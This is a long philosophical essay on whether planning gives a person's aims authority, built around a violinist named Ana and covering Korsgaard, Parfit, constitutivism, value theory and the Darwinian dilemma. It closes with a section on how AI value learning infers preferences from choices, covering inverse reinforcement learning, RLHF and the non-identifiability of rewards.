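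This helps to explain why some of Ana's aims matter more to her than others of equal strength. But her identities are as contingent as her desires. She would never have become a violinist if her neighbour had taught chess instead. She will always be her parents' child, but she could, like some people, stop treating this as a source of reasons. Korsgaard accepts that people in different societies have understood themselves in very different ways, some as souls in the eyes of God and others as bearers of a reputation. If Ana's reasons came only from being a violinist and a daughter, a plan built on those identities would be no less contingent than one built on desires.

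### From her identities to her humanity

Korsgaard therefore argues that these contingent identities depend on one that isn't contingent. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ana can reflect on her desires, so she cannot act without treating something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on her practical identities, such as being a violinist or a daughter.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any at all she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
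4. She needs a practical identity because she is human, which here means a reflective animal that needs reasons to act.
5. Her particular identities can therefore give her reasons only if she values her own humanity. *(Critics reject this step.)*
6. So if Ana has any reason to act, she must value her own humanity.

Ana can still ask whether it really matters what reflective animals do. Korsgaard thinks she has to say yes, because if she denied it she would have no reason to do anything. If the argument works, every rational agent has to value humanity in at least one case. Unlike Ana's love of music, this value would be objective in two of the senses, because all rational agents would share it and it would bind them whatever else they wanted. It still wouldn't be independent of all attitudes, since it rests on what agents must value.

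Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, discusses several critics of the step from needing an identity to valuing one's humanity. Andrea Sangiovanni grants that valuing something may consist in endorsing it on reflection, but denies that this commits anyone to thinking that reflective endorsement is itself valuable. Rae Langton similarly argues that even if all value comes from human beings, it doesn't follow that human beings are valuable, just as someone who paints a thing blue need not be blue and chicken manure can produce good roses.

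A defender could reply that Ana, unlike someone inspecting manure, is the one choosing. On Erkan's account of Korsgaard's view, Ana's purposes can guide her only if she regards her own decisions as authoritative. That seems true, but it may not be enough. A walker can follow a map without thinking that the map matters for its own sake. Ana could likewise rely on her own judgment because she has nothing else to rely on, without concluding that she has a special worth.

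### One body and many years

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit questions the self that is supposed to do the choosing. He argues that no deep fact makes Ana at twenty-five and Ana at sixty the same person. There is only a body, a brain, and a chain of memories, intentions and character traits that weakens over the years. If he is right, Ana may have less reason than she thinks to protect the lungs she will have at sixty.

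Korsgaard replied to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that the unity of a person is practical and comes from the need to act. Ana may want to be on stage in another city and at her parents' table on the same evening, but she has only one body, so she has to choose one. She also has to treat herself as lasting through time, because most of what she does takes time. If she starts learning a concerto in January, she is already counting on being the person who will play it in June. Korsgaard doesn't claim to have found a hidden self that Parfit overlooked, and in the lectures she denies that reflection proves there is one.

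This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ana could regard herself as a series of momentary selves. But it supports concern for the future only as far as her projects reach. Learning the concerto connects her with the woman who performs it in June, but not obviously with the woman she will be at sixty. Someone who never planned beyond the weekend would have very little unity of this kind, and Korsgaard would need a further argument to show that he ought to have more. The answer also doesn't settle the dispute between Parfit's nobleman and his older self. On Korsgaard's view, they have failed to make themselves into one agent, but either could restore unity by giving in to the other.

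### The unified tyrant

Suppose a tyrant's only principle is to do whatever strengthens his hold on power. He follows it every day, resists distracting pleasures and endorses every order he gives. If unity gave a person's aims their authority, his aims would seem to have more authority than those of Ana, who is torn between the orchestra and her parents.

One could reply that the tyrant's unity is fragile. Ferrero, in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), notes that Korsgaard considers it a defect for an agent to be only conditionally committed to their own unity. A tyrant who would lose his unity if he lost power might have this defect. But Ana might lose hers if she injured her hand, and some tyrants would stay unified in exile, still plotting.

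Korsgaard has a better reply, because she never claims that having a law is enough to make someone good, and she accepts that an egoist has one. To criticize the tyrant, she can say that he must value his own humanity and is therefore committed to valuing other people's. Paul Guyer, another critic Erkan discusses, argues that she hasn't shown that this commitment follows. If people create value by choosing, he sees nothing to stop them from choosing in ways that ignore everyone else's choices. We could define a rational agent as one who obeys the moral law, but then we would be assuming what the argument was meant to prove.

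### Other people's reasons

Korsgaard agrees that valuing our own humanity doesn't commit us to valuing other people's through consistency alone. If Ana's humanity makes her desires into reasons for her, consistency requires her to accept that Bea's humanity makes Bea's desires into reasons for Bea. It doesn't require Ana to act on Bea's reasons. Even if it did, the argument would show only that Ana owed it to herself to treat Bea well, and Korsgaard wants to show that she owes it to Bea.

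Korsgaard's solution is to deny that reasons are private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate. If a word meant only whatever sensation made you feel like using it, you could never use it wrongly, and so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons resemble meanings because in both cases someone sets a rule for how to go on, and it must be possible to get it wrong. So if Ana can bind herself by a reason, she must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

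Korsgaard supports this with ordinary encounters. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel you are ignoring them and will probably offer an excuse. When a student asks to see a busy teacher, they work out a time that suits them both. She thinks it would be odd to describe this as two people consulting their private reasons and announcing results that happen to match. Or suppose a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He would resent it and think the other person was obliged to stop. If he sees himself as one person among others, he has to admit that he is obliged to stop too. According to Korsgaard, he can't refuse to see himself this way, because in hearing your words as words he has already acknowledged that you are someone.

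An egoist will say that these examples show only how susceptible people are to one another's demands. Korsgaard has a fair answer in the case of the student and the teacher, who do seem to be reasoning together. The tormentor is a harder case for her. He understands the question, and if he is like the coherent Caligula, his victim's distress may be what he enjoys. Two chess players also understand each other's reasons, but neither has a reason to help the other win. The comparison with language supports the claim that anyone could in principle understand Ana's reasons, but it isn't enough to show that anyone who understands them must share them.

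If Korsgaard is right, Bea has to give weight to Ana's pursuit of music, and not only because she likes Ana or wants something in return. This would be a substantial result, similar to Smith's result about the desires to help and not to interfere. But Bea would still have no reason to take up the violin herself.

### Why be an agent?

Even if Ana couldn't act without unifying herself and valuing her humanity, she could still ask why she should act. Enoch (2006) raises this objection in *Agency, shmagency* against constitutivism, the view that the requirements of reason follow from what it is to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being similar to an agent but without the aim of constituting itself. If we tell the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can reply that it is happy with "shmactions".

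The chess rule that bishops move only diagonally binds only people who are playing chess, and it can't give anyone a reason to start playing. If the rules of agency work the same way, they bind Ana only if she has a reason to be an agent. That reason would have to come from somewhere other than agency, so agency couldn't be the source of all reasons.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, anyone who plays chess or joins an orchestra is also exercising agency, and so is anyone who gives these things up. Second, we can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but we can't suspend our agency to consider whether it is worth having, because considering reasons is something agents do. Someone who decides to take a sleeping pill chooses to interrupt her agency, but she exercises it in weighing the reasons and taking the means to her end. Ferrero accepts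 that some things, such as parrots, have no interest in agency, but a parrot reciting Enoch's speech would not be raising an objection, because only an agent can do that.

Enoch replies that even if nobody can opt out of agency, a person might still take part half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as their own. Someone forced at gunpoint to play chess, for example, can make all the right moves without caring about winning. Ferrero answers that this player is only pretending to play chess, and that pretending is itself something agents do. If Ana only went through the motions of being an agent, she would have to do so intentionally, for some reason, and so she would really be an agent.

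Enoch also objects that this strategy silences the sceptic without showing that he is wrong. Ferrero concedes that the strategy may not refute every sceptic, but doesn't think this is a serious weakness if the sceptic has no standpoint from which to make his case. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. On this view, Enoch is asking for something that constitutivists don't need. Silverstein similarly denies that the authority of agency's standards depends on agency validating itself.

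Ferrero's reply works against a critic who claims to be reasoning from outside agency. But we saw with Frankfurt that being unable to stop caring about something doesn't make it worth caring about, and being unable to stop being an agent seems no different. The reply also establishes less than Korsgaard needs. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and he sets aside which particular requirements follow from it. The tyrant has this capacity. He could agree that he can't stop being an agent and still deny that having this capacity involves constituting himself or valuing anyone's humanity. To answer him, Korsgaard would have to defend her account of agency.

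### How reason could give weight to desires

Stepping back from her desires might also leave Ana with nothing to base a decision on, as Williams warned. If her love of music is an impulse she inspects from a distance, it is unclear why it should count for more than a gust of wind that happens to push her towards the concert hall. Several philosophers sympathetic to Korsgaard have raised this problem, and some conclude that human desires must themselves be products of reason, rather like judgments that something is worth having. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, argues that they need not be, because reason can give weight to desires that come from outside it.

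Pendlebury explains this by appeal to happiness, which Kant thinks every human being necessarily seeks. Happiness is a large end made up of smaller ones, which Ana chooses from among the things she wants. Since she already seeks happiness, every desire is a candidate for inclusion, wherever it came from. She then has to consider whether she can satisfy it along with her others over her whole life, and whether morality allows it. The craving for a cigarette is a candidate too, although it will probably fail these tests.

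Ana has this end, according to Pendlebury, because she is an animal that is aware of having a future. Other animals have needs, and their desires lead them to what they need, but they don't think about their lives as a whole. We can imagine beings whose reason played no part in meeting their needs and interrupted their instincts only to stop them from doing wrong. Getting what they wanted would have no rational importance for them. In Kant's view, human reason is different because it necessarily has the task of looking after our needs.

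Pendlebury is unsure whether Korsgaard can say the same. In "The Myth of Egoism" and elsewhere, Korsgaard denies that the pursuit of happiness belongs to the nature of the will. She also thinks that a will with an end it could not reject would be unfree. That leaves her with principles for selecting ends, but the idea of determining oneself doesn't by itself require Ana to consult her desires when she selects her ends. The comparison with a state doesn't help, because the will would again be unfree if something outside it gave it the job of reviewing desires. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard says that our desires direct us towards what is good for us. She could add that securing what is good for the agent is part of what agency is, but Pendlebury finds that she never explicitly says so.

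If Pendlebury is right about Kant, making a plan does more than put Ana's desires in order. Her love of music counts because she is a creature with needs and a whole life to live, and because her reason is directed towards satisfying her desires within the limits of morality. But Bea's liking for the office and the grass-counter's pleasure in his grass count for the same reason, and if Ana stopped loving music, it would no longer count for her in this way. Pendlebury adds that it makes no sense for Ana to ask whether she has a reason to pursue happiness, because that end helps to determine what reasons she has, though Enoch's shmagent would presumably still ask.

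### The value of choosing

Erkan tries to save Korsgaard's claim that making one's own choices has objective value. One aim is to explain what is wrong with paternalism, or overriding someone's decisions for their own good. Suppose Ana's parents hide the letter inviting her to audition because they think the office would suit her better. Even if they are right, they have interfered with a decision that was hers to make.

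Langton finds Korsgaard's account of why such decisions matter paradoxical. Korsgaard says that human beings have intrinsic value and that they have it because they confer it on themselves, but intrinsic value isn't supposed to depend on anything else. Erkan adopts a solution Langton suggests. When Ana values herself, the relation holds within her, so her value can be intrinsic even though it depends on being conferred.

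A harder case is a severely depressed woman who values nothing, herself included. On Korsgaard's theory, nothing has value for her, and in a society made up only of such people, there would be no value at all. Erkan responds by giving other people a larger role. People have similar experiences of valuing things, recognize one another's reasons and hold one another responsible. Their values become shared standards through these interactions and common experiences.

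This makes value objective in a weaker sense than Korsgaard intended. She sought something that no agent could reject, whereas Erkan's standards depend on what the members of a society come to share. It also doesn't seem to capture what the woman's friends believe. They think her life matters now, even though she can't see it, and they would think so even if their society disagreed.

The value of choosing doesn't favour any particular choice either. It gives Ana's parents a reason to hand over the letter, whether she then goes to the audition or throws the letter away.

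## Do values come from the things valued rather than from the plan?

Ana explains her practising by talking about the music rather than about herself. Some philosophers accept this explanation and hold that her reasons come from what the music is like, not from her desire or plan to play. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit calls theories of this kind value-based and contrasts them with desire-based theories, on which all reasons for acting come from a person's desires or aims.

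### Reasons in the object

The two kinds of theory usually imply the same advice, because people mostly want things that are worth having, but they explain it differently. On a value-based theory, whatever makes a quartet worth playing gives Ana a reason both to want to play it and to play it. *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire* (Tanyi 2010) discusses the claim that desires transmit such reasons but cannot add to them.

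The theories also differ on what makes a reason strong. On most desire-based theories, a reason is as strong as the desire behind it, so a strong craving gives Ana a strong reason to smoke. For Parfit, the reason's strength depends on how much the thing is worth getting. He allows that a desire can matter indirectly, for instance because failing to satisfy it would be distracting. If Ana can't concentrate until her craving passes, she has a reason to relieve it, but nicotine gum might do that just as well.

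On this view, a plan can be rational and still lack authority. A man who wrongly believes his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into a canal, although he has no reason to. Similarly, Ana might devote her life to a teacher whose doctrines she wrongly thinks profound. Her plan could be consistent and sensible given what she believed, but she would have little reason to carry it out.

Music could be good in a way that cigarettes are not without having a mysterious property of goodness. This is possible on what T. M. Scanlon calls the buck-passing view, which Parfit is inclined to accept. A drug, for example, is good if it is safe and effective. These features are our reasons for choosing it, and its being good is not a further reason. Music could likewise be good because it has features that give people reasons to play and listen to it. Parfit still believes that truths about reasons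 are irreducibly normative, meaning that we can't restate them as facts about psychology or anything else in the natural world. Critics who found goodness mysterious will probably find these truths mysterious too.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that desires almost never provide reasons, and that achieving our main aims makes our lives go better only if the aims are worth pursuing. Joseph Raz defended a similar view of well-being in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks a man who spends his life gambling has a less successful life than a farmer who looks after his livestock, even if the gambler usually wins.

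This view supports the judgments that desire-based theories could not. Mira, who grew up where only boys learned instruments, is missing something worth having even if she would still be content after every correction. The suffering that the coherent Caligula causes counts against what he does, although it conflicts with nothing he cares about. The man who counts blades of grass has a reason to continue because he enjoys it, but the counting itself adds little to his life.

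### The agony argument

These verdicts will not persuade someone who doubts that anything is worth having apart from what people want. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit therefore argues from an example that almost everyone accepts. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, examines this "agony argument", which we can set out as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony that they would otherwise suffer later.
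2. Suppose that all reasons rest on the desires a person has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.
3. It is possible for someone to have no such desire to avoid future agony, even after ideal deliberation.
4. If the supposition were true, this person would have no reason to avoid it.
5. So the supposition is false.

One objection is that a feeling isn't agony unless the person who has it wants it to stop. Parfit largely agrees. He thinks that having a sensation one intensely dislikes is bad, but that the sensation is not bad in itself. But the dislike begins with the sensation. On Monday, someone may know that he will hate what happens to him on Friday and not care.

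Many desire theorists will reply that real people do care. They can add that almost anyone with something like Sidgwick's perfect forecast would want to avoid Friday's agony. This is probably true, and it explains why following a desire-based theory rarely leads to bad decisions about pain. But step 3 requires only that someone could lack this desire. Sobel, who defends desire-based theories, accepts that human psychology doesn't answer this objection. Even if it guaranteed that every human had the desire, other kinds of agent might lack it, and a theory of reasons should cover them too.

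The reply also doesn't explain why agony gives people a reason to avoid it, which is the point in dispute. We can test the claim that a pillar holds up a roof by asking what would happen without the pillar, even if nobody has removed it. Similarly, if Ana's reason to avoid agony comes from her present desire, she would have no such reason without that desire. Most people think she would still have one. A desire theorist can insist that she wouldn't, and that our reactions to such strange people are unreliable. That position is consistent, but the theorist must then tell the man on Friday that he had no reason on Monday to walk away.

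Sobel's better reply is to stop relying only on present desires. He adds the principle that Shemmer disputed, that a person's later reasons give them reasons now. On Friday the man will have a reason to escape the agony, so on Monday he already has a reason to prevent it. Parfit thinks desire theorists can't require people to care about anything in this way. Sobel answers that the principle doesn't determine what is worth caring about in the first place. It applies only once people like one thing and dislike another, which they do for no reason. He compares it to the requirement that preferences be transitive, which desire theorists have always felt free to accept. Sobel thinks that if Parfit won't call the resulting theory subjectivist, subjectivists should keep it and give up the label.

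The agony argument therefore works against Williams, who ties a person's reasons to what could motivate them now, but not against every theory that bases reasons on attitudes. On Parfit's own account, agony is bad only if the person dislikes it. People have a reason to avoid it whatever they want at present, but that reason still depends on an attitude. Parfit needs a different argument to show that music would be worth playing whether or not anyone ever liked it.

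### What is left for a plan to do

If Parfit, Scanlon and Raz are right, Ana still needs a plan, because there are far more worthwhile things than she has time for. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, points out that when we can't measure our ends on a common scale, practical reasoning has to find the best combination of them that can exist together. Rawls's counting principles can help with this. But a plan is no longer better just because it includes more aims, since adding a trivial aim hardly improves it.

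Knowing what each career is worth may not tell Ana which to choose. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, says that comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise. It may be that neither of two goods is better than the other, even after a small improvement to one. That would explain why an extra £500 from the distant orchestra doesn't settle Ana's choice between playing and teaching. On Parfit's view, what looked earlier like a gap in her preferences could accurately reflect an imprecision in how the values of the two careers compare.

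Such gaps make it risky to decide one step at a time. As in the exchanges that cost her £500, Ana can end up worse off even if no single step is for the worse. A plan helps her keep track of what she has already given up.

Raz thinks that in cases like this our reasons make several options eligible, and we choose among them. Once we have chosen, we acquire reasons we didn't have before. After ten years in the orchestra, Ana has colleagues who rely on her and skills that took years to build, so she has more reason to go on playing than to start again as a chemist. She could have become a chemist without making a mistake, and Bea made none by taking an office job. But on this view, either of them would be mistaken to think that music is worthless. A plan then has real authority, but only because the aims we choose in making it were already worth having.

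*Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* argues that this leaves too little room for what people care about. Mary wants to run a marathon for its own sake and has no interest in mountains, while Clyde wants to climb a mountain for its own sake and has no interest in running. If both activities are worthwhile, Mary has a reason to climb a mountain, and if neither is, she has no reason to run. The paper treats both results as implausible. It concludes that some reasons come from deeply held desires, while others, such as the reason to help people in need, do not.

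The first half of this dilemma is not very convincing. Mary could have some reason to climb a mountain and still do nothing wrong by staying at home, because we all have reasons to do more than we can manage. It is harder to explain why she has much more reason to run than to climb. Parfit could cite how disappointed she would be to miss the race, and Raz her commitment to it, but both answers allow her attitudes to affect her reasons.

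Matters of taste raise the same problem. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, challenges attempts by Scanlon and Parfit to explain reasons based on taste by pleasure and pain alone. If Ana likes peach ice cream and Bea likes liquorice, each has a reason to choose the one she likes, although neither has a reason to like it. So Parfit can't argue that, just because we have no reason to have a desire, it can't provide reasons.

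### Can something be good for a person who doesn't care?

A more serious objection concerns the link between what is valuable and what is good for a particular person. Suppose a life in music is worth more than a life in an office, but Bea knows exactly what a musical life would be like and it doesn't appeal to her. If the worth of a life determines how good it is for the person living it, she would still be better off as a musician. Railton rejects this sort of conclusion in *Facts and Values*. He thinks what is good for someone must be able to attract them, at least if they were rational and aware of the facts, and that anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

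Railton doesn't require that people already want what is good for them. This matters in cases like that of Maria von Herbert, which Langton discusses in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. Maria was a young woman who wrote to Kant in 1791 after a love affair had ended. In a later letter, she said that nothing attracted her any more and that she was indifferent to almost everything. Langton thinks that happiness would obviously be good for Maria, whether or not she valued it. Railton can agree if a well-informed Maria, thinking clearly, would want happiness for her actual self.

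But her indifference might survive full information, since her depression didn't come from overlooking some fact. Even then, it would be hard to believe that happiness wasn't good for her. Perhaps we should require only that a good could come to engage the person once it was part of their life. Happiness would pass this test for Maria. Music might pass it for Mira, who has never had the chance to play, and fail it for Bea, who has tried it and still feels nothing.

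Most value theorists could accept this weaker requirement. They can say that music is worth pursuing but isn't good for everyone who pursues it. Raz similarly thinks that people flourish by pursuing valuable activities wholeheartedly, so a reluctant violinist gains less from playing than an enthusiastic one.

Some philosophers want to connect motivation with value itself, not just with a person's good. Sobel quotes a passage in which Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Railton say there seems nothing for value to be "wholly apart from what moves, or could move, valuers". Parfit thinks this confuses what gives us reasons with what motivates us. But if reasons and motivation are separate, he has to explain why people so often want what they have reason to want. Korsgaard remarks that theories like G. E. Moore's, on which goodness belongs to things regardless of anyone's interest in them, can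 make this match seem too accidental.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street develops this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People who avoided injury, looked after their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection has strongly influenced what humans are inclined to value. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asks those who believe that values are independent of our attitudes to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to those values.

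If natural selection influenced our attitudes in ways unrelated to what is really valuable, our situation is like one Street describes, in which we set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides set the boat's course. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we test each value against others that evolution has also influenced.

The other possibility is that selection favoured ancestors who recognised what was valuable. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who valued their children's survival took better care of them, and more of those children survived. This would have happened whether or not the survival of children was independently valuable. Vision is different, because we have to mention the tiger to explain why believing that one was nearby helped our ancestors.

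Street's own constructivism avoids the dilemma because it makes values depend on the attitudes that evolution has helped to shape. Enoch tries to answer the dilemma while keeping values independent. He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good and that selection gave us attitudes that promote it, so our attitudes roughly match the truth even though our ancestors never detected it. Street's followers object that he assumes one of the values in question, since creatures like us would believe survival was good even if it wasn't. Enoch can respond that we can't check any of our faculties without relying on some of them. That is fair, but our beliefs about tigers help explain how we came to have reliable eyes, and our beliefs about value don't seem to help in a similar way.

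Even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that people who believe in independent values have little reason to trust their own views about what those values are. Such values might still exist. Agony is again a special case. If it is bad because we dislike it, evolution helped make it bad by giving us the dislike, so there is no coincidence to explain. Ana's love of string quartets probably did nothing for her ancestors' survival, so natural selection may not have distorted it directly. But someone who thinks quartets have independent value still has to explain how humans were able to notice it.

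### Two distinctions in goodness

So far, the choice has been between value that comes from wanting something and value that the thing has regardless of us. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often conflate two distinctions. The first is about where a thing's value comes from. Its value is intrinsic if the thing has it in itself, and extrinsic if it comes from another source. The second is about whether people value the thing as an end or as a means. The table crosses these distinctions, with some examples adapted from Langton.

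| | Valued as an end | Valued as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Has value in itself | A person whose friends care about her for her own sake | The same person, when a schemer uses her |
| Has value from another source | Money, when a miser hoards it | Money, when Ana spends it on strings |

The miser is mistaken, but not everyone in his box of the table is. Someone might treasure a pen for its own sake because Abraham Lincoln wrote with it. The pen's value depends on its history, and it doesn't have to be useful. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) names Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill among the philosophers who accept that things can be valuable for their own sake without being intrinsically valuable.

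This allows a middle position, in which music could be an end for Ana, rather than a means to pleasure, and still owe its value to people's interest in it. Korsgaard adds that an interest is only the beginning of a justification, and that a thing is good only if there is sufficient reason to bring it about. A malicious pleasure can fail this test even though someone wants it. If Ana's love of music passes the test, playing is good, and she isn't merely lucky to care about it, since her caring is part of what makes it good. But it is hard to say what counts as a sufficient reason. Korsgaard bases the test on something unconditionally good, which in her reading of Kant is the good will or humanity, so her critics will again ask why everyone must value that.

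Langton denies that value of this kind is objective in the sense of independent of our attitudes. An umpire who calls "Out!" is trying to report what happened, but a boss who shouts "Out!" at an employee makes it true that the employee is out. If our interest in music makes it good, we are more like the boss. Langton also observes that a thing can get its value from something else without getting it from anyone's attitudes. Penicillin could cure infections long before anybody knew of it or wanted it, and its usefulness depended on what bodies are like.

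Perhaps music is partly like penicillin, and its value depends on what humans can hear and enjoy rather than on what they happen to want. We would still need to explain why enjoyment is worth having, and the explanation may depend on our attitudes after all. But this view would let us say that Mira has missed something good even though she never wanted it, without saying the same about Bea.

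## What do a person's choices reveal about what they value?

Anyone who wants to help Ana needs to know what she values, whether music is good because she wants it or because of what it is like. Designers of AI systems have a similar problem, because they want the systems to act on what people care about, and nobody can write all of that down. In value learning, an AI system infers what people want or value from evidence about them. Most of that evidence is their choices, but a choice depends on what the person believes, which options she has and how well she reasons, as well as on what she values.

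### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that rates a result. For chess, the numbers are easy to choose: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write a rule that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a way to estimate a reward function from the behaviour of people who already know what to do. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The system starts with a guess at this function, works out how someone with it would behave, and adjusts the guess until that behaviour matches the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

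Economists independently developed mathematics very similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

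Chatbot developers mostly rely on comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores each response so that the differences between scores predict people's picks, and train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Both methods work with observed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose or from the comparisons they are asked to make.

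### Ana's hundred evenings

People don't always choose the option they value most, so both methods need to allow for inconsistency. The usual way is to assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). For two options, *a* and *b*, this gives

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(a)) + exp(βu(b))]

The number β measures how closely choices follow utility. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the better option more reliably.

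Suppose Ana gives a paid lesson instead of practising on 73 of 100 evenings. The formula implies that β times the difference in utility equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), which is about 1. Calculating the difference itself requires β, which nobody has observed.

| Assumed β | Utility of teaching minus utility of practising | What this says about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | She prefers teaching |
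| 2 | About 0.5 | She prefers teaching by less, but follows her preferences more closely |
| −1 | About −1 | She prefers practising, and tends to choose what she likes less |

All three rows predict exactly 73 evenings of teaching. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the rewards makes no observable difference if the noise is rescaled to match. Such rescaling is harmless as long as the same β applies to all of Ana's choices, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. The change of sign matters much more, because a system that accepted the last row would try to keep her from teaching.

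The formula also does not explain what happened on the other 27 evenings. Some researchers treat them as lapses. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, Ana always picks what is best for her at the time. But she knows things the observer doesn't, for example that a pupil is ill or that she herself feels like playing. A small β then reflects the observer's ignorance rather than any fault in her reasoning.

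In either version, we can tell how much she prefers teaching only because her choices vary. If she taught on all 100 evenings, her preference might be slight or enormous. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove something similar about people who are still finding out what they like. If we know only that a person's average loss from choosing badly approaches zero as her choices improve, we can learn which option is best for her, but in general not how much better it is. We can recover the size of the differences if she keeps choosing noisily, with a known β, while her own estimates approach the truth.

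### What Ana believes about orchestras

Another possible explanation of the hundred evenings is that Ana has largely stopped practising because she believes orchestras are closed to her. Suppose a lesson is worth 1 to her and she values practice only as preparation for a post. If she thinks no orchestra will hear her, an evening's practice is worth 0, so with β = 1 she teaches on 73 evenings. Suppose orchestras are in fact open to her, and an evening's practice would be worth 2 to her if she knew. The difference would then be −1, and she would practise on 73 evenings and teach on 27.

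An observer who left Ana's belief out of the model would conclude that she likes teaching more than practising. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If Ana needed the lesson fees for her rent, the observer could mistake that need for a love of teaching too. Mira's town kept girls from learning instruments, and an observer who left that out could conclude that she had no interest in learning one.

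Rawat and Rust explain why more observations of the same kind don't help. Many combinations of rewards and beliefs predict the same behaviour, so an observer has to know or assume one to infer the other. In one study they mention, researchers could infer what professional tennis players believed about where to aim their serves because it is safe to assume the players wanted to win. To infer what Ana wants, we would have to know what she believes.

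A change in circumstances can help us choose between explanations. If Ana starts practising every night after a letter arrives saying that the local orchestra is recruiting, the explanation based on her belief becomes much more plausible. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards can be recovered, except for an added constant, from behaviour in two environments that work differently enough. But the proof assumes that we know how a person's rewards lead to her actions. If Ana might be systematically mistaken in ways we don't know, we also have to interpret her response to the letter.

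### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation that fits her behaviour, though scientists often choose between explanations this way. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so the problem can't be a shortage of data.

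For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce Ana's actual behaviour. To see whether simplicity narrows the choice, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
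- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always chooses the worst option available.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation must also predict her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It will probably be longer, since it has to specify that she loves music, needs money and underestimates her chances, and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give several arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

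Their result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we start with the sensible explanation, reverse everything Ana wants, and give her a planner that reverses it back, her behaviour stays the same. She now hates music and loves poverty, but consistently acts against her own desires. The program is longer only by the equivalent of two minus signs. This generalizes the last row of the table, where β was −1.

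The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. This is a modest restriction, although there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

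Nobody would take seriously the idea that Ana hates music and fails to avoid it every day. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and think this shows that people interpret one another using shared assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare their result to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, since what Ana wants is a fact about her. But we still have to decide which of her actions are mistakes, and that requires a standard of good reasoning. When Korsgaard's drinker pours vinegar into a martini, we blame his eyesight rather than concluding that he likes vinegar, because we already have views about what people probably want.

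Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with Bob and stays in the hand. She may think her cards are better and want his money, or she may think his are better and want to flatter him by letting him win. If we could see that she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above a half, we could conclude that she is after the money. But we would still have to know which part of her thinking represents the chance of winning, and that is hard to work out for a human brain.

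### Learning from people who make mistakes

Research published in 2026 confirms that extra assumptions are needed and shows what some of them achieve. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several experts who compare the same kinds of options, though some are unreliable or even give reversed answers. The method estimates both the rewards and how far to trust each expert. The answers determine these only up to a change of scale, which can be negative. We could therefore reverse all the rewards, distrust everyone we had trusted, and fit the answers just as well. To choose the right version, the method assumes that most of the experts are reliable. This assumption is sensible, but it wouldn't protect us from a mistake that most people make.

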